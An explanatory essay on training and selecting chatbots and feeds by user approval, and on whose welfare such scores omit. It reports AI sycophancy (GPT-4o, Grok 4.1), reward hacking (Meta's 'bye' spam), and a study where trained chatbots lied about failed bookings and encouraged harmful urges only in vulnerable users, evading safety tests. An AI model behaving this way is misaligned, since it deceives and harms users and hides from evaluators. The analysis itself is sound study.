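Each of these experiments changed the feeds of at most a few thousand people, or of a small share of users. Stray and colleagues also couldn't change what their participants saw on their phones, where most people use social media. If a whole platform adopted one of the new rankings, politicians and journalists would have a reason to write more constructive posts, and the effect on polarisation might be larger. Users' experience could also improve, since there would be more good posts to show them, but it could get worse if they started seeing the extra news on their phones.

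## What happened when chatbots were trained and chosen on user approval?

Training a chatbot on user approval changes what it writes, whereas ranking a feed by approval only changes which existing posts people see. The best-documented case is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o. OpenAI published two explanations of what went wrong, and reporters interviewed more than 40 current and former employees.

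### The April 2025 update

For each update to GPT-4o, OpenAI's engineers tested many small changes to training separately and then combined the promising ones. The April update included changes to memory, fresher data and an additional reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

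An invented example shows how harmless changes can add up to a harmful one. Suppose that the primary signal gives a frank answer 0.6 and a flattering one 0.5, while users' thumbs give them 0.5 and 0.8. If thumbs have a weight of $w$ and the primary signal has the rest, training favours flattery when

$$0.5(1-w) + 0.8w > 0.6(1-w) + 0.5w$$

which happens when $w$ is above 0.25. Starting from a weight of 0.1, one change that adds 0.1 leaves the frank answer ahead, and so does another change of the same size. Both together raise the weight to 0.3, and the flattering answer wins.

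*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes how OpenAI chose the version it released. The company narrowed many candidates to the handful that did best on intelligence and safety tests, then tried those on some users in an A/B test. Users preferred the answers of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. The results of OpenAI's offline tests, which use a fixed set of prompts, also looked good. But none of the tests OpenAI required before a launch measured sycophancy, and the safety tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users.

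Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, also tried HH and said it felt off. It was too eager to keep the conversation going and praised users extravagantly. OpenAI wrote that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing, but three employees told the reporters that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss it. OpenAI released HH anyway because the users who had tried it seemed to like it.

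The release finished on Friday, April 25. Users soon complained about the flattery. When one jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the model replied that the idea had potential. Late Sunday, OpenAI changed the instructions that the model receives before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

The complaints don't prove that the A/B test mismeasured users' preferences, since most users may have liked HH. After the release, people could also compare conversations and see that ChatGPT was calling everyone a genius, which is hard to notice from one's own chats.

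Going back to the previous version, called GG, didn't remove the flattery either. GG dated from late March, and Sam Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic. OpenAI kept GG because an older version would have been worse at maths, science and coding.

### Approval in training and in the release decision

OpenAI used user approval both as a training target for HH, a version of GPT‑4o, and as a reason to release it. The company's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the model's sycophancy to training that had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Its second explanation, a few days later, also called the decision to launch a mistake.

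The evidence about the launch is clear, since OpenAI says it overrode its testers' doubts because users had reacted positively. It's harder to say how much the thumbs signal contributed to the flattery. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI's teams concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. OpenAI's account is more tentative, and neither of its posts compares the same model with and without the new signal. GG also complicates the explanation, because it was already too flattering in March and OpenAI didn't add the signal until April. Earlier training on thumbs data may have contributed, or OpenAI may have picked earlier updates partly because users liked being flattered.

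*A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users* argues that choosing models by retention can have this effect without anyone training on it. The post notes that OpenAI bought Statsig, an A/B testing company, in September 2025. The size of the effect depends on how much the candidates differ. Suppose that a candidate's approval score is its usefulness plus its flattery, and that these vary independently, following bell curves with standard deviations $\sigma_u$ and $\sigma_f$. The best of five candidates will on average score about 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, so its expected extra flattery is

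$$1.16 \cdot \frac{\sigma_f^2}{\sqrt{\sigma_u^2 + \sigma_f^2}}$$

and its extra usefulness is the same with $\sigma_u^2$ on top. If $\sigma_u = 1$ and $\sigma_f = 0.5$, the winner is 1.04 points more useful than the average candidate and 0.26 points more flattering. That is a good trade for one release. But after five releases, each starting from the last winner, flattery will have risen by 1.3 points.

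Training on approval can make this worse. If engineers weight thumbs data differently in each candidate, the candidates will differ more in flattery. With $\sigma_f = 1$, the winner is only 0.82 points more useful than average and also 0.82 points more flattering. The A/B test is then more likely to pick a flattering model when OpenAI most needs it to catch one. OpenAI's A/B tests include thumbs ratings among other measures, so they aren't an independent check on a model trained on those ratings.

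### What Meta's chatbot learned from hearts

Han and colleagues reported the results of Meta's experiment with heart reactions. The experiment isolates the effect of training because its three versions differed only in how much weight they gave to predicted hearts.

| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
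| Unsafe answers on safety tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of acceptable requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The researchers describe the loss of helpfulness as 4% with the lower weight and 16% with the higher one. These percentages are hard to interpret because a preference model's scores have no natural zero, and only the gaps between them matter. By the formula for preference models, a gap of 0.25 means that annotators would prefer the original version's answer about 56% of the time, which is a noticeable but moderate loss.

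The increase in "bye" is the clearest sign of **reward hacking**, in which a model raises its score without doing what the score was meant to measure. People often leave a heart as they finish a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message in the training data to have one. The most heavily trained version sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to users who typed gibberish. Both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. HH, by contrast, pushed too hard to keep conversations going, so training on approval can push a chatbot in opposite directions depending on what people click and when.

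The goodbyes explain little of the rise in hearts, though. If messages with "bye" kept getting twice as many hearts as average, using the word in an extra 2% of answers would raise hearts by about 2%. Most of the other 26 points probably came from a more cheerful tone, with more exclamation marks. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Some of this may be a real improvement, since people who chat for company have good reason to prefer a cheerful partner. But the model that predicted hearts was bad at telling true answers from false ones, and Han and colleagues thought it was probably useful only for improving tone or style.

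The 9.7% gain at the lower weight is uncertain, with a statistical range from under 1% to about 19%. The real range is probably wider, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though the same person may send many. For future training, the researchers suggest counting predicted hearts only when an answer also scores well for helpfulness. The current method adds the scores together, so a high enough score for predicted hearts can make up for a lower helpfulness score.

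### Targeting a few vulnerable users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what training on approval could do if some users reward harmful answers. The researchers trained small models, mainly Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with other language models playing the users. Each round of training moved the chatbot towards answers that got a thumbs-up and away from those that got a thumbs-down.

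In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a trip and the booking tool failed. The simulated user couldn't see the error and tended to react badly when the chatbot mentioned it. After training, the chatbot often claimed to have made the booking, or questioned whether the user should travel. In another setting, the chatbot acted as a therapist to users who described urges such as taking drugs, and it learned to encourage those urges.

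Williams and colleagues also ran a version in which only 2% of users rewarded such encouragement, since it would be unrealistic to assume that everyone does. These users' background notes suggested that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. The trained model encouraged harmful behaviour in these users and gave the rest appropriate advice.

Suppose a share $v$ of users are vulnerable and reward a harmful answer with one extra point of approval, while everyone else takes one point away. Giving harmful answers to everybody changes average approval by $v - (1-v)$, which is −0.96 when $v$ is 2%. Giving them only to the vulnerable users changes it by $+v$, or +0.02. Targeting therefore raises average approval however small the group is, as long as the model can recognise its members. Paid annotators are harder to exploit in this way because the model usually has no information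 about the person who will judge its answer.

Averages hide harm to small groups of users. If 2% of users were vulnerable and the model gave harmful advice to nine in ten of them, fewer than 2% of all users would receive any, and average approval would have gone up. Williams and colleagues ran standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity on the model trained with 2% vulnerable users, and it scored no differently from the original model. Those tests use general prompts, which lack the cues that trigger the harmful advice.

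The attempted fixes didn't work reliably. Adding safety examples did little to reduce the harmful advice, even when they made up three quarters of the training data, but it improved the model's scores on safety tests. The researchers also used another model to remove harmful conversations before training. In the booking setting, the chatbot then stopped lying but talked users out of booking more often, which is harder to identify as a fault.

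No real people took part, and the researchers chose settings where they expected problems. The experiment shows that training can produce targeting when the incentive exists, but not how often real users provide that incentive. The groups at risk are a small share of users but still include many people. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT may not have caused those signs, but an average over 800 million weekly users would show almost nothing about how it treated these people.

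### Where users' feedback finds real faults

Dislikes seem to be more useful than likes. OpenAI wrote that "a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong", and users' reactions helped it recognise the problem with HH within two days of release. At Meta, new users whose share of thumbs-down was ten percentage points higher had 7% lower odds of being active in the second week. The version with the lower weight on hearts also refused fewer acceptable requests. Users' annoyance at needless refusals is useful feedback that a cautious company could easily overlook.

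The best evidence comes from Chai, an app where people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, its developers compared a version with no scoring model to versions that used one of three scoring models to pick the best of several drafted replies. The comparison lasted 30 days. Users could ask for a new reply if they disliked the first, and two of the three models were designed to avoid replies that would prompt such a request.

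| What the scoring model looked for | Conversation length | Users returning on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Avoiding replies that people rejected hardly lengthened conversations, but it brought back far more users than choosing replies that kept them talking. This fits Kleinberg and colleagues' argument that a return visit is better evidence of benefit than a longer session. When star ratings guided the choice, picking replies likely to get at least two or three stars out of four lengthened conversations by about 9%, while picking likely four-star replies had no clear effect. Since 84% of ratings were already four stars, the top rating probably did little to identify especially good replies.

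These gains are still in app use, not in users' welfare. The paper is also not very polished, with placeholders where some figures should be.

Negative feedback can also mislead. The simulated users in the booking experiment gave the chatbot negative feedback for honestly reporting an error, and Meta's heart model sometimes gave low scores to correct refusals. A company could avoid some of this by using thumbs-down ratings to choose which conversations its staff read, rather than training on the ratings directly. Staff can see from the conversation whether the user was unhappy about a mistake or an unwelcome truth, which the rating alone doesn't show.

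### Would long-term satisfaction have been a better target?

In its first explanation, OpenAI promised to change how it used feedback so as to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". Geekflare reported that by August OpenAI described its aim as long-term usefulness, not just whether users liked a particular response.

The change would help with flattery that loses its appeal and with advice whose faults become obvious later. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, the warm chatbots partly lost their appeal.

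Targeting long-term satisfaction wouldn't help people who never discover the harm, or whose standards have shifted so that honest advice now seems cold. A lot also depends on how OpenAI measures it. If OpenAI uses return visits, the new target might have favoured HH, since people in the A/B test came back to it more often. A longer test might have reversed that result, but some of the people who later suffered most were coming back every day for hours.

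Long-term signals are also hard to train on. Someone who sends ten messages a day gets about 300 answers in a month, and one survey reply at the end can't show which of them helped. Han and colleagues warn that very long-term signals such as retention can be much harder to model than hearts. Training for long-term approval could also encourage slower kinds of influence, as in Carroll and colleagues' example of Bob. Williams and colleagues found their own trials with up to ten steps too unstable to show this.

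OpenAI's second explanation dealt more directly with the release decision. The company promised to test for sycophancy before launching a model and to block a launch over problems with the model's behaviour, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to run early trials with volunteers and to give its testers' judgement more weight. Volunteers may like a new model more than other users do, so those trials could add to the same bias. Giving testers the power to stop a launch is more promising, because they had noticed that something was wrong with HH.

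### Since the rollback

OpenAI measured sycophancy when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. *GPT-5s Are Alive* quotes the company's results from an offline test where lower scores are better. The main GPT-5 model scored 0.052 and the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145. In early A/B tests, sycophancy in real conversations fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying ones. A company that measures flattery can evidently reduce it a great deal. *GPT-5s Are Alive* still raises the concern that training against obvious flattery will eventually produce a subtler kind.

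In October, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model with advice from more than 170 mental health experts. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), the update reduced responses that fell short of the company's own standards in sensitive conversations by 65–80%. OpenAI also introduced a test for emotional reliance on the chatbot. Language models graded the baseline safety tests in the addendum. Psychiatrists at Stanford and Common Sense Media found that GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. An MIT lab also found an improvement, except in how the model responded to people who felt addicted to chatbots.

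Such tests matter more for chatbots than they would for a tool that people use only at work. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of chatbot interfaces, cites OpenAI's finding that about 70% of consumer use of ChatGPT is unrelated to work. After the rollback, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not made people seeking deeply personal advice a primary focus.

Approval and safety still seem to conflict sometimes. Some users found GPT-5 cold, and in his "Code Orange" message that October, Nick Turley told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. OpenAI also let people choose a "friendly" personality. Users may have disliked GPT-5 for other reasons, such as losing a model they were used to, so their reaction doesn't show that less flattery was the cause.

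xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, reported a sharper contrast when it released Grok 4.1 in November 2025. In blind comparisons during ordinary use, people preferred the new model to the previous one 64.78% of the time, according to xAI's *Grok 4.1* (2025). But xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) gives a sycophancy rate of 0.19 when the model reasons before answering and 0.23 when it doesn't, compared with 0.07 for Grok 4. The test asks a factual question and suggests a wrong answer, then checks whether the model goes along with it. The model card also reports slightly more dishonesty under pressure than Grok 4 showed. xAI says that training against sycophancy reduces it, which could be true even though the finished model was still worse than Grok 4.

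People may have preferred Grok 4.1 because they liked how it wrote, not because it agreed with them, since xAI had trained it for style and personality, using other AI models as judges. Comparing one pair of models isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. A company that tests several candidates before each launch could learn more by recording every candidate's approval and sycophancy scores. If the candidates that users like best are usually the most sycophantic, the company should give approval less weight when choosing among them.

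## Whose welfare does a score over current users leave out?

Even a perfect survey of a product's users would miss everyone else the product affects. A company can correct for users who ignore the survey by following up with them or giving more weight to respondents like them. It can't do this for those an in-app survey never reaches, such as a student who isn't on Instagram, a man whose wife asks a chatbot about their marriage, an animal, or someone who will be born in 2080.

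Suppose that an app makes each of its 100 users better off by 1 unit of welfare and makes 300 other people worse off by 0.5 each. A survey of users would show a gain of 100, but the true total is

$$100 \times 1 - 300 \times 0.5 = -50$$

If an app affects three non-users for every user, it does more harm than good once each non-user loses more than a third of what each user gains. An ordinary A/B test wouldn't show the non-users' losses, because it compares users with other users.

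Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, calls this a question of standing, meaning whose values a system takes into account. His examples include a self-driving car that learns how to drive from its passengers. Going faster suits the passengers, but using less energy is better for almost everyone else. A study he cites found that programming alone could change such a car's energy efficiency by 13%. Baum argues that designers can't leave the question of standing to the system, because the people whose values are counted at the start decide whose values are counted later. In the United States, for example, women first got the vote when men voted to give it to them.

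### People who don't use the product

A social media platform can affect people who aren't on it, for instance because their friends make plans there or because it spreads divisive political content. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that measured such effects in money, with more than 1,000 American college students. The researchers first asked TikTok and Instagram users how much they would want to be paid to deactivate their accounts for four weeks while everyone else stayed on. They then asked how much users would want if the other participating students at their university also got offers to deactivate. Finally, they asked how much students would pay, or want to receive, for all the participants at their university to leave, themselves included.

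| Users' average answer, for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment they would want to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment they would want if others also got offers to leave | $39 | $37 |
| Amount they would pay for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |

Students had a reason to answer honestly because their answers determined which real offers they might get. About 90% of users put a positive value on their own access. But 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users put a negative value on the platform's existence at their university. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a **product market trap**, in which people feel pressure to use a product they would prefer didn't exist. The most common reason for staying was fear of missing out.

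When others use TikTok, let $a$ be the value to a user of using it too and $b$ the value of staying off it, and let a world without TikTok be worth 0. A user who leaves alone loses $a - b$, which averages $55. If we treat everyone's leaving as a world without TikTok, $a$ averages −$24, so $b$ averages −$79. The average user is worse off because TikTok exists, but would be much worse off if they alone left.

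Retention depends on $a - b$, so it can rise because the app gets better or because life without it gets worse. Suppose a new feature made staying off TikTok $10 worse and did nothing for users. They would then want $65 to leave, more of them would stay, and non-users would be $10 worse off. An earlier draft of the research, *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2023), points out that companies have an incentive to do this. Its example is the green bubble that marks texts from people without iPhones and can make them feel left out. In *How do social media platforms trap users in networks*, Donaldson (2026) reports similar research from UNSW Business School, which concludes that platforms don't need to addict people as long as leaving is worse than staying.

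Non-users disliked the platforms even more. In the experiment, 83% of TikTok non-users would have paid something for a campus without TikTok, and 56% of Instagram non-users would have paid something for one without Instagram. Including non-users raised the average payment for TikTok's removal from $24 to $43, so their own average must have been higher than that. The evidence for Instagram is much weaker, because the 2023 sample had only 25 people who didn't use it, compared with 304 for TikTok.

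Some of these people may have disapproved of TikTok without suffering from it. The researchers checked for a general dislike of apps by running the same experiment with map apps, and only 5% of students said they would prefer a world without those. But someone can like map apps and still despise TikTok. If a non-user would pay $60 because he thinks the videos are stupid, it's doubtful that the videos make his own life worse.

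The estimated size of the trap also depends on the question. Only 33% of TikTok users said they would prefer to live in a world without it, while 60% put a negative value on its presence at their university for four weeks. For Instagram, more users said they would prefer a world without it (57%) than put a negative value on its presence at their university (46%). Many users refused to take part, some because they didn't want to be without an account while their friends still had one, so the sample may lack the people who value the platforms most. On the other hand, deactivating only participants' accounts would leave many other users on the platforms, so students might have paid more for a complete shutdown.

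### People whom users talk about

Two people who quarrel can ask the same chatbot about it and both come away satisfied. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, gave ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek 1,000 disputes from a Reddit forum, presenting each side in a separate conversation. In one dispute, a 15-year-old was angry that their mother had gone out for drinks without making dinner. In the mother's version, she asked whether she was wrong to have a much-needed night out. Both were told they weren't in the wrong.

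DeepSeek took both sides in 43% of disputes in its consumer app and in 82.3% through its developer interface. A model answering at random would do so 25% of the time. Klem and Peters required a one-word verdict, and a chatbot that could explain itself might have told mother and child that each had a point. But if both pressed thumbs-up, the company would record two successes and learn nothing about the argument at home. Both are users, so the company could have surveyed either one, but it would not have asked about the conversation the other person had about them.

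One participant in *I Talked to an AI Chatbot, So What's Next?* (2026), a study of young adults in the United States, felt more confident about confronting someone because ChatGPT agreed with them, and told the other person that they could ask the chatbot. A chatbot that takes both sides would agree with the other person too. In the experiments where flattery made people less willing to repair a conflict, Cheng and colleagues found that the flattering answers were also less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. Training could reinforce this habit, since *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) examined datasets of preferred answers that developers use to train chatbots and found that they reward it.

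When a user clicks thumbs up or thumbs down, the company stores the conversation, which may describe a friend's illness or a husband's affair. The friend or husband never agreed to share anything with the company.

### Animals

A tourist who asks an AI travel agent for an authentic cultural spectacle in Seville might get a ticket to a bullfight, enjoy it and give the agent five stars. In *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight*, Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on 13 requests like this one, none of which mentioned animal welfare. The situations included camel rides, greyhound racing and captive dolphins. An agent that booked at random would choose an option that didn't exploit animals 65% of the time on average. Claude Opus 4.8 did so 64.7% of the time, and the other nine models did worse, with GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 at 19%.

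The researchers wrote each request so that a harmful option matched it best. The agents were mostly giving users what they had asked for, so these scores don't show that the models prefer bullfights to flamenco. A satisfaction score would therefore miss the problem, since users tend to be happiest when an agent matches their request well. A recommender that ranks options by relevance would have the same fault.

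The models avoided harm in 83% of bookings for the dolphin swim in Hawaii but only 2% for the camel ride in Morocco. They did better on activities whose welfare problems get more publicity, though 13 situations are too few to confirm the pattern. If the pattern holds, animals get consideration mainly where people have already complained on their behalf. Similarly, *Speciesism in AI* (2025) found that models could recognise statements that discriminated against animals but often treated those statements as morally acceptable, especially when they concerned farmed animals. *Speciesism in Natural Language Processing Research* (2024) argues that researchers should take animals' interests seriously, and suggests that most researchers are unaware of the bias in their data and models.

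A cow can be well or badly off but can't report it in a survey. Researchers can watch her behaviour or scan her brain, though Baum warns that interpreting the results requires sweeping assumptions. He also suggests that robots managing livestock might treat animals worse than farmhands do if they learned their values only from humans, because a farmhand may feel some empathy, while the robot would be following the farm's managers.

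### People not yet born

Future people can't answer either, so a company that wants to consider them has to rely on people alive today. But people's concern for the future varies enormously with how researchers measure it. Baum cites a review of 41 studies in which the discount rate, the yearly rate at which future gains and losses count for less, ranged from −6% to infinity. A loss of 100 in fifty years counts as about 2,200 today at −6%, 23 at 3%, and nothing at an infinite rate. The choice of study could therefore determine whether a product's pollution matters more than anything its users say.

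Even if future people could report their satisfaction, there would be another problem, because choices made now affect who those people will be. Each person grows from a particular egg and sperm, so if their parents had met other partners or conceived a month later, someone else would exist instead. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a society that uses up its natural resources, which makes life slightly better for people now and much worse later. That policy also changes whom people meet and when they have children, so after a century or two, nobody alive would have existed if the society had conserved its resources. As long as their lives are worth living, they can't say that the policy made them worse off. Most people still think it was the wrong choice, and the difficulty of explaining why is known as the **non-identity problem**.

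When a dating app changes its ranking formula, it changes who meets whom and therefore which children are born. Suppose the company asked those children thirty years later whether they were glad their parents had met. Nearly all would probably say yes under either the old formula or the new one, so their answers couldn't show which formula was better.

Present choices also affect what future people will want. Someone who grows up with an AI companion may find human friends tiring and rate the companion highly. A user who misses GPT-4o had standards before using it, and researchers could in principle have asked about those standards then. But a person who has had a companion since infancy may never have had standards that it hadn't influenced.

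One answer to the non-identity problem is to compare how well lives go, without requiring that any particular person be made worse off. If the same number of people will exist either way, the outcome with better lives is better, even if different people live them. Outcomes with different numbers of people are harder to compare, and philosophers disagree about whether a larger population with slightly worse lives could be better. Nobody can predict which children will be born under a given ranking formula, so companies have no reason to choose one formula over another just because it changes who is born. Pollution can be a reason, because it predictably makes life worse for whoever exists.

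### What a company owes to outsiders

A company might accept all this and reply that it works for its users, so it owes them good service and owes everyone else only a duty not to wrong them, for example by spreading lies about them or helping someone hurt them. People accept similar behaviour from lawyers, who would be bad at their job if they gave the other side's interests as much weight as their client's. If a tenant asks a chatbot to help recover a deposit that the landlord has unfairly kept, the chatbot should help, even though the landlord loses as much money as the tenant gains.

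The rival view is that equal interests count equally, whoever reports them. It easily explains what is wrong with the app that helps 100 people and harms 300. The view seems to give the wrong answer in the deposit case, where the gains and losses cancel out, but its defenders can reply that everyone benefits from having advisers who take their side within limits.

The two views largely agree about the quarrel between mother and child. A chatbot that tells both of them they are right, without hearing the other side, may damage their relationship, and it also gives at least one user poor advice. The views differ over TikTok. A student who opens an account doesn't wrong the students who stay off it, and it's hard to name a duty to them that TikTok breaks merely by being popular. So on the first view there is little to object to unless the company deliberately makes non-users feel excluded. On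 the second view, non-users' losses count, but it is still unsettled whether their mere disapproval should count too.

Under the first view, the bullfight case depends on whether bullfighting wrongs the bull. If it does, an agent that sells tickets contributes to that wrong, even where bullfighting is legal. Under the second view, the bull's suffering counts as much as equal human suffering, but we don't have a good way to compare it with a tourist's pleasure.

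Future people raise problems for both views. If wrongdoing requires a victim who would otherwise have been better off, a company could pollute for centuries without wronging most of the people who live with the results, because they would not have existed otherwise (the non-identity problem). The second view, which adds up everyone's welfare, can object to the pollution, but future people may so outnumber current users that the users' welfare hardly affects the total.

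The first view seems roughly right for a single conversation, because people need advice from someone who is on their side. It's much less convincing when a company ranks a billion people's feeds, since small losses to outsiders can add up even if no one treats them badly. The disagreement is also about what companies owe people, which doesn't change who is better or worse off. Even a company whose only duty to outsiders is not to wrong them needs to know how its product affects them before it can claim to have met that duty.

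### Who can answer for them?

A company can ask some outsiders directly. *ASIDE* (2026), a paper about conflict between partners, cites 25 experiments in which people understood someone better after asking for that person's view, but not after trying to imagine it. A company that wants to know how its app affects non-users should therefore survey a sample of them rather than ask its staff to guess. This gets harder as a product spreads, because fewer non-users remain. About 93% of the students whom Bursztyn and colleagues recruited for their Instagram experiment already used it.

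The people users discuss are harder to reach, because a company can't contact a husband about his wife's conversation without betraying her confidence. It can instead test its chatbot on both sides of the same dispute, or recruit pairs of people who agree to describe an argument to the chatbot separately and later report how things went.

Animals and future people need a proxy to answer for them, such as an advocate with a say in product decisions or an impact assessment, in which experts estimate before launch whom a product will affect and how badly. One objection is that proxies bring in their own values. An advocate who values wilderness or economic growth, for example, will tend to conclude that future people want the same. Brazilek and colleagues had to make such judgements too. They used published welfare criteria to decide which activities counted as harmful, but no independent experts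 have checked their decisions. Someone who thinks camel rides are harmless would give the same bookings a better score. The researchers also left out fish, octopuses and insects, whose sentience is more disputed.

There is also a risk of deliberate abuse. Baum, in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, discusses how people could manipulate the values an AI system learns from society. A company that appoints its own proxies could choose people likely to approve of its products.

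Leaving outsiders out treats their losses as zero, though, so it isn't neutral. In the example with 300 outsiders, each really loses 0.5. Suppose proxies put the loss anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8. The total then lies between +40 and −140, a wide range that still excludes the users' score of +100. Any estimate above 0 and below 1 is closer to the real loss than zero is. The objection is stronger when proxies more than double a real loss or report one that doesn't exist.

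Companies can sometimes test how accurate advocates are by asking them to predict what non-users will say, then surveying the non-users. They can't survey animals or future people, so it would be better to publish the users' score alongside estimates from advocates who disagree than to combine everything into one number.

Acting on a proxy's judgement can take little effort. When Brazilek and colleagues told the models that they worked for a travel company that valued what was good for people, animals and places, the share of harmless bookings rose by 17 to 77 percentage points, and Claude Opus 4.8 reached 94%. The researchers acknowledge that some of the improvement may come from models' general tendency to follow instructions. If so, an agent whose company told it to value local tradition might book more bullfights.
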